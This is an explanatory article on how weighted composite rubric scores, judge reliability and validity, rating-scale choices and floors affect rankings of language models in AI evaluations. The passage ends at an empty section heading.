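# Composite Rubric Scores: Reliability, Validity and the Effect of Weights on Model Rankings

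## What a composite score is and how its weights decide a ranking

A composite score is a single number calculated from several scores by a stated rule, usually a weighted average. Clinicians use composite scores in psychological testing because they tend to be more reliable and valid than single scores, as the textbook chapter *Composite Scores* explains. Evaluators of AI models use them for a similar purpose. Open-ended questions often have no answer key, so a judge rates each language model's answers on several dimensions, such as correctness, safety and clarity. The evaluator then combines the ratings into one score and ranks the models by it.

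The judge, a person or another AI model, works from a rubric that sets out the dimensions and the rules for rating a response on each. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric-based evaluation, separates analytic rubrics, under which the judge scores each criterion independently, from holistic ones, under which the judge gives a single overall score. A holistic score isn't calculated from parts, so it is not a composite, and a reader cannot tell how much safety counted in it. Analytic scores show which criteria a model fails and let the evaluator measure how consistently judges apply each one.

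### From ratings to a ranking

The procedure is short. Every model answers the same prompts, and the judge rates each response on each dimension. For each model the evaluator averages the ratings on a dimension over all prompts, multiplies each average by a weight and adds the results:

composite score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Here m₁ to mₖ are the model's mean ratings on the k dimensions, and w₁ to wₖ are the weights. If the weights don't add up to 1, the evaluator divides the total by their sum. The weights in the formula are called nominal weights. A dimension's effective weight is its share of the variation in the composite, which can be quite different from its nominal weight.

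*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models this way on 400 prompts. Each prompt is a message from a fictional person who does not mention that circumstances such as statelessness or a travel ban limit their options. An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rates the reply from 1 to 5 on comprehension (whether the model grasped the situation), capability (whether the person can act on the advice), tone and honesty. Comprehension and capability each have a weight of 3/8, because they are what the benchmark is designed to test, and tone and honesty each have a weight of 1/8. GPT-6.1 Sol, with means of 4.41, 4.17, 4.76 and 4.62 in that order, ranks first with a composite of 4.39. The judge also rates the risk of harm, which *HearsayBench* reports separately.

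GPT-6.1 Sol ranks first in that table whatever the weights, since it has the highest mean on all four dimensions. Second place depends on the weights. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 3.99 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 3.95. The two tie on capability, Gemini is slightly ahead on comprehension, and Claude is ahead on tone and honesty. If comprehension and capability each had half the weight, Gemini would take second place by less than 0.02.

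An evaluator can also calculate a composite for every response and then average the composites. The result is the same if the weights are the same for every prompt, because the mean of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the means. Some evaluations use different weights for different prompts. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between automatic methods for grading long research reports, in which each question has its own weights for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 203 research tasks its own list of about 20 pass-or-fail requirements, each with a weight between 0 and 1. A report's score on a task is the total weight of the requirements it meets divided by the total weight of all the requirements,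 and the agent's final score is the unweighted average over tasks. When weights vary by prompt, a reader who has only a model's average on each dimension cannot recalculate its composite or work out what it would be under other weights.

### One set of ratings, two rankings

An invented example shows how the weights affect the composite score. Three models, A, B and C, answered the same prompts, and a judge rated every response from 1 to 5 on correctness, safety and clarity. The table gives each model's mean ratings and its composite score under two sets of weights. Each set lists its weights in the same order as the dimensions.

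| Model | Correctness | Safety | Clarity | Composite, weights 0.5/0.3/0.2 | Composite, weights 0.3/0.5/0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.06 (1st) | 3.86 (3rd) |
| B | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.00 (2nd) | 4.12 (1st) |
| C | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.93 (3rd) | 3.91 (2nd) |

Under the first weights, model A's composite score is 0.5 × 4.4 + 0.3 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 4.06. The second set of weights moves 0.2 from correctness to safety, and A falls from first place to last although no rating has changed.

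The order changes because A leads B by 0.6 on correctness and 0.3 on clarity but trails by 1.0 on safety. Under the first weights, A's overall lead is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Moving 0.1 of weight from correctness to safety reduces that lead by 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.16, so a shift of less than 0.04 is enough to put B in front. The weight at which two models tie is their crossing weight. Both sets of weights are defensible. A company choosing a model for internal code review might prefer the first, and a health service the second.

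Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The two rankings in the table agree only on the order of B and C, one of the three pairs, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. Rankings with ties need a modified formula.

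The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. Over the three models it is 0.31 for correctness, 0.50 for safety and 0.21 for clarity (dividing the summed squares by two, one less than the number of models), so the models differ most on safety. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (they move in opposite directions) to 1 (they move together). It is 0.84 between correctness and clarity and −0.98 between correctness and safety, so the more correct models have lower safety ratings. Three models are far too few to establish such a pattern in general, but this ranking is so sensitive to the weights because correctness and safety ratings move in opposite directions.

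### Reliability and validity

All of this takes the ratings as given. Whether they deserve that is a question of reliability and of validity.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the standard account, every observed score is a true score plus error, where the true score is the average over endless repetitions of the measurement. Reliability is then the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, two older AI judges that scored the same responses 50 times. Error therefore made up 23 per cent of the variance in GPT-4.1-mini's scores and 42 per cent in GPT-4o-mini's. The mean scores of competing responses in that study were only 0.19 to 0.36 points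 apart.

The ratio depends on the responses as well as on the judge. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the responses' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same judge with the same errors has a reliability of 0.5. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates the effect with KR-20, a coefficient that estimates reliability from how consistently the yes-or-no items of a checklist rank the responses. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72 per cent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the responses varied. On a real set of 180 short answers, it was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. A reliability figure published without the spread of the scores therefore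 gives little information about the judge.

Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of what a score measures. For example, the same ratings may support the claim that B writes more cautious answers but not the claim that B is safer to deploy.

A score can be reliable without being valid. If the judge in the example rated safety by looking for disclaimers, and Model B added one to every answer, B would score 4.4 each time the evaluator repeated the test. Repeating the test would not reveal the fault, because a mistake that the judge makes every time is part of the true score in the reliability formula, not error. B would consistently rank first under the second set of weights because of its disclaimers. To prevent this, the instructions for the HearsayBench judge list giving credit for generic disclaimers as an error to avoid.

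Real judges can also be consistent without being accurate. When Wang and colleagues were choosing a judge for LifeSearch, they ran each candidate three times on 402 requirements that experts had already labelled pass or fail. Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning switched off gave the same answer in all three runs for 99.0 per cent of the requirements. This was the highest consistency of the 11 configurations, but its accuracy was the lowest, at 75.62 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort was almost as consistent, at 98.8 per cent, but its accuracy was 84.25 per cent, a difference that the consistency figures don't show.

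*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when they should. It compares a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck on one reading, which is perfectly stable but useless. Seven AI judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits to the claims altered only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others altered what the claim covered or how strongly it committed, for example by removing a hedge, and human annotators had confirmed that these changed the correct verdict. With each judge set to be at least 90 per cent stable under style edits, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of those edits, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that called for a change. The study covers only overclaiming, and a judge that misses a deleted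 hedge might still notice a wrong dosage. But it shows that stability under irrelevant changes is no evidence of sensitivity to relevant ones, so an evaluator has to test for both.

### Telling responses apart and telling models apart

A judge's ratings can be used to pick the best of five drafts or to rank models. Picking a draft requires ratings that distinguish between responses to one prompt, while ranking models requires ratings that distinguish between models on average, over many prompts. A judge that does one well may not do the other well, and the two uses require different statistics.

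The natural checks at the response level are how often the judge agrees with expert labels on individual responses and a reliability coefficient that treats responses as the objects being measured. The natural checks at the model level are the uncertainty in the difference between two models' averages, the agreement between two rankings of models, and a reliability coefficient that treats models as the objects being measured.

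A judge that is poor on single responses can still rank models quite well, because averaging over many prompts shrinks its random mistakes. Suppose that the difference between A's and B's composites on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1 point. One prompt then gives almost no evidence of which model is better. Over 400 prompts, the standard error of the average difference falls to 1/√400, or 0.05, which is still nearly as large as A's lead of 0.06. But if the judge consistently favours A's style by 0.1 point, adding prompts does not reduce that bias, which is larger than A's lead.

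Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured both effects. Nine AI judges rated answers from 42 systems (14 models, each in three prompt configurations) on a scale from 0 to 5. On the questions of MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, two widely used sets of open-ended prompts, differences between systems accounted for only 4.1 to 4.5 per cent of the variance in the ratings. The rest came from the questions, the judges, their interactions with the systems, and noise. Averaging recovers much of the signal. With one judge and 30 questions, the reliability of a system's mean score on MT-Bench is 0.46. But with a single judge it can never exceed 0.60, however many questions are added, because each judge is biased towards some systems and against others. This ceiling is low partly because the panel included a deliberately weak judge. With a panel of six current judges, the single-judge ceiling rises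 to 0.80.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared three research agents on 65 questions, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. The judges agreed more consistently about which questions were hard than about which agent was best. Both ranked Gemini DeepResearch above OpenAI DeepResearch, but the gap was statistically significant under one judge (p = 0.003) and not under the other (p = 0.219). Judges' scores can therefore correlate highly across questions because some questions are harder than others, even when the order of the top two agents is unsettled.

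Iranmanesh and colleagues checked their judge against a second one, GPT-5.5, on a subset of responses. The two judges' composite scores for individual responses had a correlation of 0.77, but the judges ranked the models identically.

The same statistic can be calculated at different levels, and the results are then not directly comparable. The organisers of the AEOLLM-2 competition calculate Kendall's tau among the reports written for each question and then average over questions, which gives a response-level figure. The best team reached 0.56 on the weighted overall score. The LifeSearch team instead compared the overall ranking from its scores with a human ranking and found a tau of 0.81.

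The level also matters when an evaluator chooses a judge. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ranked candidate judges by how often they agreed with people on single responses and, separately, by how well they reproduced human rankings of models. The model-level results were more consistent with one another than the response-level results, even when the models and prompts changed. Response-level results agreed less with the model-level results when the test set used adversarial answers, which no real model had written, than when it used natural ones. A judge's record at ranking real models is therefore better evidence for choosing a leaderboard judge than its score on adversarial response pairs.

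## Deciding whether the dimensions belong in one score, and how they may offset each other

In the running example, the more correct models have lower safety ratings. Whether that is a reason to keep correctness and safety as separate scores depends on what the evaluator wants the composite to be.

In a reflective measure, the parts are signs of one underlying quality. Shwartz, Restuccia and Rosen (2015), in *Composite Measures of Health Care Provider Performance*, give the example of a student who does well on mathematics tests because they are good at mathematics. The ability causes the scores, so they should rise and fall together. In a formative measure, the parts jointly define the result. Socio-economic status, for instance, combines education, income, occupation and residence. These parts need not correlate, since a pay rise improves a person's status without giving them a degree.

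The reflective model has one equation for each part:

xᵢ = λᵢq + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the rating on part i, q is the underlying quality, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the quality affects that rating, and eᵢ is everything else that affects it. If the ratings and the quality all have a standard deviation of 1 and the e terms are uncorrelated with one another and with q, the correlation between two parts is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. The formative model has a single equation, the weighted sum from the previous section, sometimes with an extra term for whatever the parts leave out. In this model, the correlations between parts can be positive, negative or zero (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015, *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*).

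### Which kind of measure a rubric is

*A model and its fit lie in the eye of the beholder* (Edelsbrunner, 2022) suggests two questions for distinguishing reflective from formative scores. Does the underlying quality plausibly cause the ratings, and could one part replace another without changing what the score means? The example composite of correctness, safety and clarity is formative, because replacing safety with a second clarity rating would change what the score means. Three yes-or-no checks on clarity might well be reflective, because a clear writer would tend to pass all three and a fourth check could replace any of them.

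Many rubrics are therefore mixtures, with reflective items within each dimension and a formative composite across the dimensions. The survey American hospitals use to ask patients about their stay has the same structure. Shwartz and colleagues report that it averages four questions about nurses, such as how often they listened carefully, into one nursing score. Combining that score with scores for doctors or the hospital environment would need a separate decision about weights.

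The evaluator has to decide whether a measure is reflective or formative from the meaning of its dimensions, preferably before seeing the data, because correlations can't settle the question. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, warns against concluding that a measure is formative because its parts correlate poorly, since badly designed reflective items correlate poorly too. High correlations don't prove that a measure is reflective either. The parts of a formative measure can happen to correlate, and a judge's general impression can influence every rating (covered in a later section).

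The implications of a correlation between dimensions depend on this decision. If a company claims that its composite measures one general quality of responses, a correlation of −0.98 between correctness and safety is strong evidence against the claim. Even high correlations support it only if the dimensions correlate less with measures of other things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks that correlate no better with each other than with a test of history trivia. Their scores might then reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks rather than anything specific to mathematics.

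If the company instead says that the composite expresses what it wants from a model, the negative correlation is not a flaw. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026), which evaluates systems that look up documents before answering, averages completeness, conciseness and verifiability. Users want answers to be both complete and concise, even though improving one tends to worsen the other. The weights in such a composite express how much an organisation values each quality, and correlations can't show how much it ought to value them.

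Designers of formative indices may still prefer some correlation. The methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) describes mostly positive but not strong correlations as desirable. Its designers found that one indicator, fairness and non-discrimination, correlated at 0.93 with its dimension and was therefore somewhat redundant. They considered giving it less weight but kept equal weights, because those were simpler and easier to communicate.

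A formative composite needs a check that its dimensions cover everything it is meant to measure. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) treats this check as mandatory for formative measures and useful but optional for reflective ones. Leaving out safety changes what the score defines as a good model, whereas leaving out one of ten interchangeable clarity checks only makes a score slightly noisier.

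Edwards objects to formative measurement altogether. A survey designer would reject a question that asked for one rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, because nobody could tell which of the three a score of 4 referred to. Edwards argues that asking three separate questions and adding up the answers brings back the same ambiguity. This is a strong objection to treating the sum as a measurement of a real property called "quality", but it has less force against a composite that an organisation uses as a decision rule, provided that the organisation publishes the rule and the separate ratings. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) takes roughly this view, defining composites as weighted aggregates that people build for theoretical or practical reasons. It avoids the term "formative" because it has acquired too many meanings.

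### The dispute over sum scores

Psychologists have argued for years about the simplest composite, the sum score, which adds up the items of a test with equal weights. An average is a sum score on a different scale. In *Thinking twice about sum scores*, McNeish and Wolf (2020) relate sum scores to factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates underlying qualities, called factors, from the correlations between items. They show that a sum score matches the result of a factor analysis with one factor in which every item has the same loading and the same error variance. They therefore argue that anyone who uses a sum score should show that this restrictive model fits.

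Their example uses the scores of 301 students on six short measures of cognitive ability, three verbal and three of speed. Two students had the same total of 28, one with 15 points on the verbal measures and 13 on speed, the other with 6 and 22. A one-factor model that estimated a separate loading for each measure gave the verbal measures far more weight, so it placed the first student 1.43 standard deviations above average and the second 0.88 below.

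Widaman and Revelle (2023), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement and analysis*, reply that using a sum does not commit anyone to that model. If the items measure one thing, a sum is often adequate even when the loadings differ, though the loadings determine which reliability formula is correct. Sums also have the practical advantage that their weights stay the same from study to study, while factor analysis estimates new ones from each sample. They add that the six measures were designed to capture two abilities. A single score, whether a sum or a factor score, summarized them poorly, so the two students are weak evidence against sums in particular. McNeish and Wolf's own analysis supports this, since a model with separate verbal and speed factors fitted the data much better.

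Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, defend the sum score. Under many common models of how people answer test items, people with higher sums have more of the underlying quality on average, so the sum is a sound way to rank them. Even when no one-factor model fits, a sum can be useful if it predicts something of practical importance. McNeish (2024), in *Practical implications of sum scores being psychometrics greatest accomplishment*, worries that researchers may take this defence as permission to use sum scores without validating them. McNeish cites a review that found validity evidence for only 2 per cent of 288 scales in health psychology.

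For rubric scores, the dispute is mainly about the items within a dimension. An evaluator who averages ten checks into a correctness score should test whether they measure one thing, as McNeish and Wolf and their critics Widaman and Revelle all recommend. The composite across dimensions is a different case. McNeish and Wolf concede in a footnote that a sum may be closer to a formative measure, and Edelsbrunner argues that a sum is appropriate where it matches the researcher's definition of the construct. That definition still needs a defence, because equal weights are a claim that the parts matter equally, and Edelsbrunner asks researchers to justify them as they would any other weights.

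### How much one dimension may make up for another

A weighted average is a compensatory rule, since strength on one dimension offsets weakness on another at a fixed rate. With weights of 0.5 for correctness and 0.3 for safety, a gain of 0.6 points in correctness offsets the loss of a full point in safety, however low safety already is. Avila and colleagues describe this danger as cancellation, in which an average can hide the score that matters most.

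A geometric mean limits compensation. It multiplies the scores and takes a root, and with weights w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1 the formula is:

geometric mean = m₁^w₁ × m₂^w₂ × … × mₖ^wₖ

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses a weighted geometric mean for its index of AI capability because it penalises uneven profiles. Under this rule, a small gain on a dimension raises the composite score in proportion to the dimension's weight divided by its current score. With equal weights, an extra 0.1 on Model A's safety, now 3.4, raises the composite score 4.4/3.4, or 1.29, times as much as an extra 0.1 on its correctness, now 4.4. As a dimension's score falls, offsetting each further drop takes a larger gain on another dimension.

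Under non-compensatory rules, a high score on one dimension cannot offset a low score on another. The minimum rule gives each model its lowest dimension score. A floor excludes any model that scores below a set level on a dimension, and the evaluator ranks the rest by some other rule. The table applies the rules to the running example with equal weights.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Arithmetic mean with a safety floor of 3.5 |
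|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.000 (2nd) | 3.976 (2nd) | 3.4 (3rd) | Excluded |
| B | 4.033 (1st) | 4.025 (1st) | 3.8 (tied 1st) | 4.033 (1st) |
| C | 3.900 (3rd) | 3.899 (3rd) | 3.8 (tied 1st) | 3.900 (2nd) |

The geometric mean widens B's lead over A from 0.033 to 0.049 but leaves the order unchanged. The effect is small because every rating lies between 3.4 and 4.4. Under the minimum rule, A falls to last place, and B and C tie because B's lowest rating, for correctness, equals C's lowest, for clarity. The safety floor removes A under any weights, including the first set in the previous section, which ranked A first.

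An average is defensible when gains on one dimension make up for losses on another. Someone who edits every draft before using it, for example, may accept rougher prose in exchange for fewer errors. A geometric mean suits cases in which users need some of every quality and want balance, but only if zero means the quality is absent. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 have a geometric mean of 2.92. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same ratings become 4, 4 and 0, with a geometric mean of 0. Renumbering the scale this way can change a ranking by geometric mean, though never a ranking by weighted average.

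The minimum rule makes sense when the weakest dimension determines whether a response is usable, and when a 3 for clarity is as bad as a 3 for safety. Because only the lowest dimension counts, A's score would still be 3.4 if its correctness rose from 4.4 to 5.0. Measurement error also lowers the score on average. If a model's true mean is 4.0 on each of three dimensions, and each measured mean has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of the three will on average be about 3.92.

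A floor is easiest to defend when the evaluator can say what goes wrong below it, such as a pharmacist having to rewrite the dosage advice. Wanting to exclude the bottom third of models doesn't justify a floor, because that cutoff depends on how the other models score.

Evaluators also have to decide whether a floor applies to a model's average or to each response. B's average safety rating of 4.4 could come from ratings of 5 on 85 per cent of prompts and 1 on the other 15 per cent. A floor on the average would not reveal those low ratings. Health-care evaluators handle such cases with all-or-none scoring, which measures the share of patients who received every treatment step they were eligible for. The equivalent for AI models is the share of responses that meet the floor on every dimension.

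All-or-none scoring changes rankings more in some cases than in others. Shwartz and colleagues review a comparison of 334 hospitals in which it produced nearly the same ranking as a score that gave credit for each step (a correlation of 0.93). Among 60 family practices, its correlation with other methods was only about 0.80.

### What a floor costs when scores are noisy

A small measurement error changes an average only slightly, but it can change whether a model passes a floor. Suppose safety ratings of single responses have a standard deviation of 1 and the test has 100 prompts, so the standard error of a model's mean is 0.1. If A's true mean is 3.4, it has about a 16 per cent chance of reaching the 3.5 floor. A model with a true mean of 3.6 has the same chance of failing. With 400 prompts, both chances fall to about 2 per cent.

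Each additional floor makes it more likely that a model will be wrongly excluded. With 100 prompts, a model whose true mean is 3.6 on all three dimensions would clear a floor of 3.5 on each of them only about 60 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

Star ratings for health-care providers have the same weakness. Shwartz and colleagues report an analysis of 112 nursing homes run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, in which four of the five lowest-ranked homes in the four-star group had more than a 40 per cent chance of belonging in a lower group. One remedy is to treat scores close to a floor as undecided and run more prompts before excluding a model.

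Using more prompts does not correct for a judge that is consistently strict. If a judge scored safety half a point lower, C would get 3.4 and fail along with A. A floor is therefore specific to the judge as well as to the rubric.

### A published scheme with floors

Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, proposes a scheme for investment banking that combines an average with minimum scores. A judge rates each output from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: factual accuracy, traceability to sources, numerical consistency, completeness, source discipline (adding nothing that the sources don't support), usefulness for a decision, and ease of review. For high-stakes regulated work, Ahuja recommends requiring a composite of at least 4.0 and at least 3 on every dimension, and treating any score of 0 or 1 as disqualifying. The last condition is redundant for a single output, because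 a 0 or 1 is already below 3, but it matters if the minimum of 3 applies to averages across outputs.

On the usefulness dimension, the floor of 3 means that a reviewer can use the output by applying their own judgment, whereas a 2 means that the reviewer must add significant content first.

Ahuja tested four models on five kinds of task, including writing a one-page profile of a company from its filings. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and equal weights, the composite scores on the profiles were 4.48 for GPT-5.5, 4.05 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.00 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 2.33 for Llama 3.3 70B. The first three models reach the required average. But Sonnet and Opus average 2.67 on usefulness, so only GPT-5.5 passes when the floor is also applied to these averages.

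Changing the weights would hardly have the same effect. Ahuja suggests giving usefulness a weight of 15 per cent for this kind of task. With Ahuja's weights, Sonnet still passes the threshold with 4.03, while Opus narrowly misses it with 3.98.

A small change in scoring could reverse the exclusions, however. The profile averages are all multiples of a third, which suggests that each is an average over three profiles. If so, one more point for usefulness on a single profile would raise either Claude model to 3.00, enough to clear the floor. Ahuja's discussion also describes the two models' profiles as acceptable to a reviewer after adjustment, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that would reject them.

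Scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5.5, used as a second judge, gave composites 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than Sonnet did. Ahuja therefore advises readers to compare scores only within one judge, but a fixed threshold of 4.0 is harder to reach with a judge that scores lower. Anyone who adopts the scheme would need to check what a 3 and a 4 from their own judge mean by comparing them with human reviewers' assessments.

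### Publishing the composite beside its parts

Shwartz and colleagues conclude that composites are a useful complement to individual measures. A patient choosing a hospital can take in one number more easily than dozens. But a hospital manager who sees the composite fall has to look at the separate measures to find out what to fix.

The patient survey also asks for a holistic rating of the hospital from 0 to 10. The rating reflects the patient's own priorities, which no formula could supply, but the hospital doesn't learn what those priorities were.

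Some AI evaluations already publish detailed results alongside a summary. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) does so for each model, because a single aggregate would obscure the detail. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of single numbers. Their benchmark, *EmbodiedGovBench*, tests whether people can keep robots under control, using seven dimensions that include unauthorised actions, recovery from failure and response to human override. They argue that no single notion of safety can replace the seven, since a robot can complete its task while doing something it had no permission to do.

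Publishing separate scores lets a buyer apply a different rule from the publisher's, though a buyer who has to choose one system must still weigh the dimensions somehow. A health service that saw only the equal-weight composites, 4.000 for A and 4.033 for B, would think the two models almost interchangeable. If it also saw the safety ratings, 3.4 for A and 4.4 for B, it could set its own minimum safety rating and rule out A.

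## Choosing the rating scale for each dimension

A minimum safety rating is only useful if the scale separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. A judge could rate safety as yes or no, from 1 to 5, or from 0 to 100. Responses of different quality get the same rating more often when the scale has fewer levels.

### What a coarse scale loses

The loss is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no rating. Suppose that the safety of responses follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that a judge, making no mistakes, marks each response as above or below the median. Let z be a response's safety in standard deviations from the mean, and let b be 1 for responses above the median and −1 for those below. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their correlation is the average of their product. That product is always the size of z without its sign:

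correlation = average of b × z = average of |z| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

So even a perfect judge's yes-or-no ratings correlate at only 0.80 with safety itself, and their correlations with other measures shrink in proportion. If safety correlates at 0.50 with an expert's scores, the yes-or-no ratings correlate with those scores at 0.40, or at 0.33 if the expert's scores are also split at their median.

A two-level scale correlates best with safety when it splits the responses at the median. If 95 per cent of responses pass, the correlation falls to 0.47. Five levels that the judge uses equally often give a correlation of 0.94, so a finer scale can add little.

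AI judges seldom use the levels equally, though. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges scoring from 1 to 10 nearly always gave high scores, often above 8, to the responses that people or other raters had preferred, and only slightly lower scores to the rejected ones. This bunching at the top is called a ceiling effect. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini rated 2,284 responses from 0 to 5 and gave 78.9 per cent of them a 5. Many were correct answers to mathematics and science questions and deserved full marks, but the average was also 97.4 per cent of the maximum on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts.

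Ratings that cluster at the top of the scale can lose more information than a scale with too few levels. If 80 per cent of responses get a 5 and the rest are spread evenly over the four lower levels, the ratings have a correlation of 0.71 with the underlying quality, lower than for a yes-or-no split at the median. In a composite, a dimension on which nearly every response gets a 5 adds nearly the same amount to every model's score, whatever its nominal weight.

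### Equal numbers and unequal steps

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they put responses in order. Averaging them treats them as an interval scale, on which all steps are the same size.

Suppose one model gets 5 and 3 for safety on two prompts, and another gets 4 and 4. Both average 4. If levels 3, 4 and 5 are worth 0, 1 and 3 points to the user, the first model leads 3 points to 2. This could be true if a pharmacist can send out a response rated 5 unchecked but has to check one rated 4. If the levels are worth 0, 2 and 3 points, perhaps because a response rated 3 omits a warning that patients need, the first model trails 3 points to 4.

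Averaging ratings is defensible when the evaluator has described the levels so that each step matters about equally to the user. If the composite is meant as a decision rule, judging whether the steps matter equally is a value judgement, like choosing the weights.

It is also defensible when the order of the models doesn't depend on the size of the steps. A model's average value on a five-point scale is:

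average value = v₁ + s₂P₂ + s₃P₃ + s₄P₄ + s₅P₅

Here v₁ is the value of a rating of 1, sₖ is the value added by going from level k−1 to level k, and Pₖ is the share of the model's responses rated k or higher. If one model's share is at least as large as another's at every level, its average is at least as high, however unequal the steps are.

Models A and B from the running example could fail this test. Suppose again that 85 per cent of B's safety ratings are 5s and 15 per cent are 1s, while 60 per cent of A's are 3s and 40 per cent are 4s. B has more responses rated 4 or higher, but A has more rated 2 or higher. If all steps on the scale are equal, B's mean is a full point higher. If the step from 1 to 2 is worth eight times as much as each of the others, A leads. That valuation is plausible for a health service in which a 1 means dangerous advice.

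### How weights create apparent precision

A composite can look much more precise than the ratings behind it. With three dimensions rated from 1 to 5 and equal weights, the total for a response is a whole number from 3 to 15, so there are 13 possible scores. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the composite runs from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, a grid of 41 values. (Two of them, 1.1 and 4.9, can't occur, because the smallest possible change from either end is 0.2.)

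Unequal weights can produce more distinct composites without any extra information from the judge. When three dimensions are each rated from 1 to 5, ten different sets of ratings add up to 12, and equal weights give them all the same composite. Weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for clarity spread those ten sets from 3.5 to 4.4. For example, in that order, ratings of 5, 4 and 3 give 4.3, ratings of 4, 4 and 4 give 4.0, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 3.7. Weights of 0.47, 0.31 and 0.22 would give each of the 125 possible sets of ratings its own composite.

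Using weights to break ties is legitimate if the weights reflect what the evaluator values, but it misleads readers who take the second decimal place for a finer judgement of quality. Two responses that both score 4 on all three dimensions remain tied under any weights, even if one is noticeably better.

Chen and colleagues report that one team in the AEOLLM-2 competition had its judge score about twenty criteria per report separately and combined them with the rubric's weights, which produced scores without ties. The team had identified ties as a major source of error for judges that give a single overall score. Breaking a tie helps only if the resulting order is right more often than chance. The team came first on readability but sixth of eight overall, behind one of the organisers' baselines, which used a general-purpose model as the judge. Its readability scores also drew on a statistical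 model of the reports' structure, so even that win is weak evidence for splitting up the criteria.

### What averaging over prompts can recover

Rating responses on a coarse scale can still produce fine-grained scores for models. For example, a model's average over 400 yes-or-no ratings can take 401 values. Averaging reveals small differences between models when response quality varies enough that some responses fall on each side of a cutoff between ratings.

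Suppose the clarity scores of two models' responses are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and one model's average is a tenth of a standard deviation higher. If the weaker model passes a pass/fail clarity check half the time, the stronger one passes about 54 per cent of the time. The check then needs about 1.6 times as many prompts as a continuous scale to detect the difference equally well. If about 95 per cent of responses pass, it needs about 4.5 times as many.

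Adding more prompts of the same kind does not help distinguish two models if their responses differ in quality but always get the same rating. If both models always get a 5, both averages stay at 5.0. If one model's answers are always slightly clearer but both models' answers always fall within level 4, both averages stay at 4.0. A yes-or-no check also gives a barely adequate response the same score as an excellent one, so two models with the same pass rate will tie even if one model's passing responses are much better.

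Choosing among responses to a single prompt is harder because there is nothing to average over. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score responses to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave both responses the same score in 67 per cent of the pairs compared. Picking the highest-scoring of four responses, with ties broken at random, achieved 21 per cent of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have.

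When the same judge gave two responses equal scores, it could often still tell which was better if asked to compare them directly. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent. Among pairs that the scores had tied but the reference labels had not, it agreed with the labels 78.5 per cent of the time. But in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring.

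### How many levels people can use

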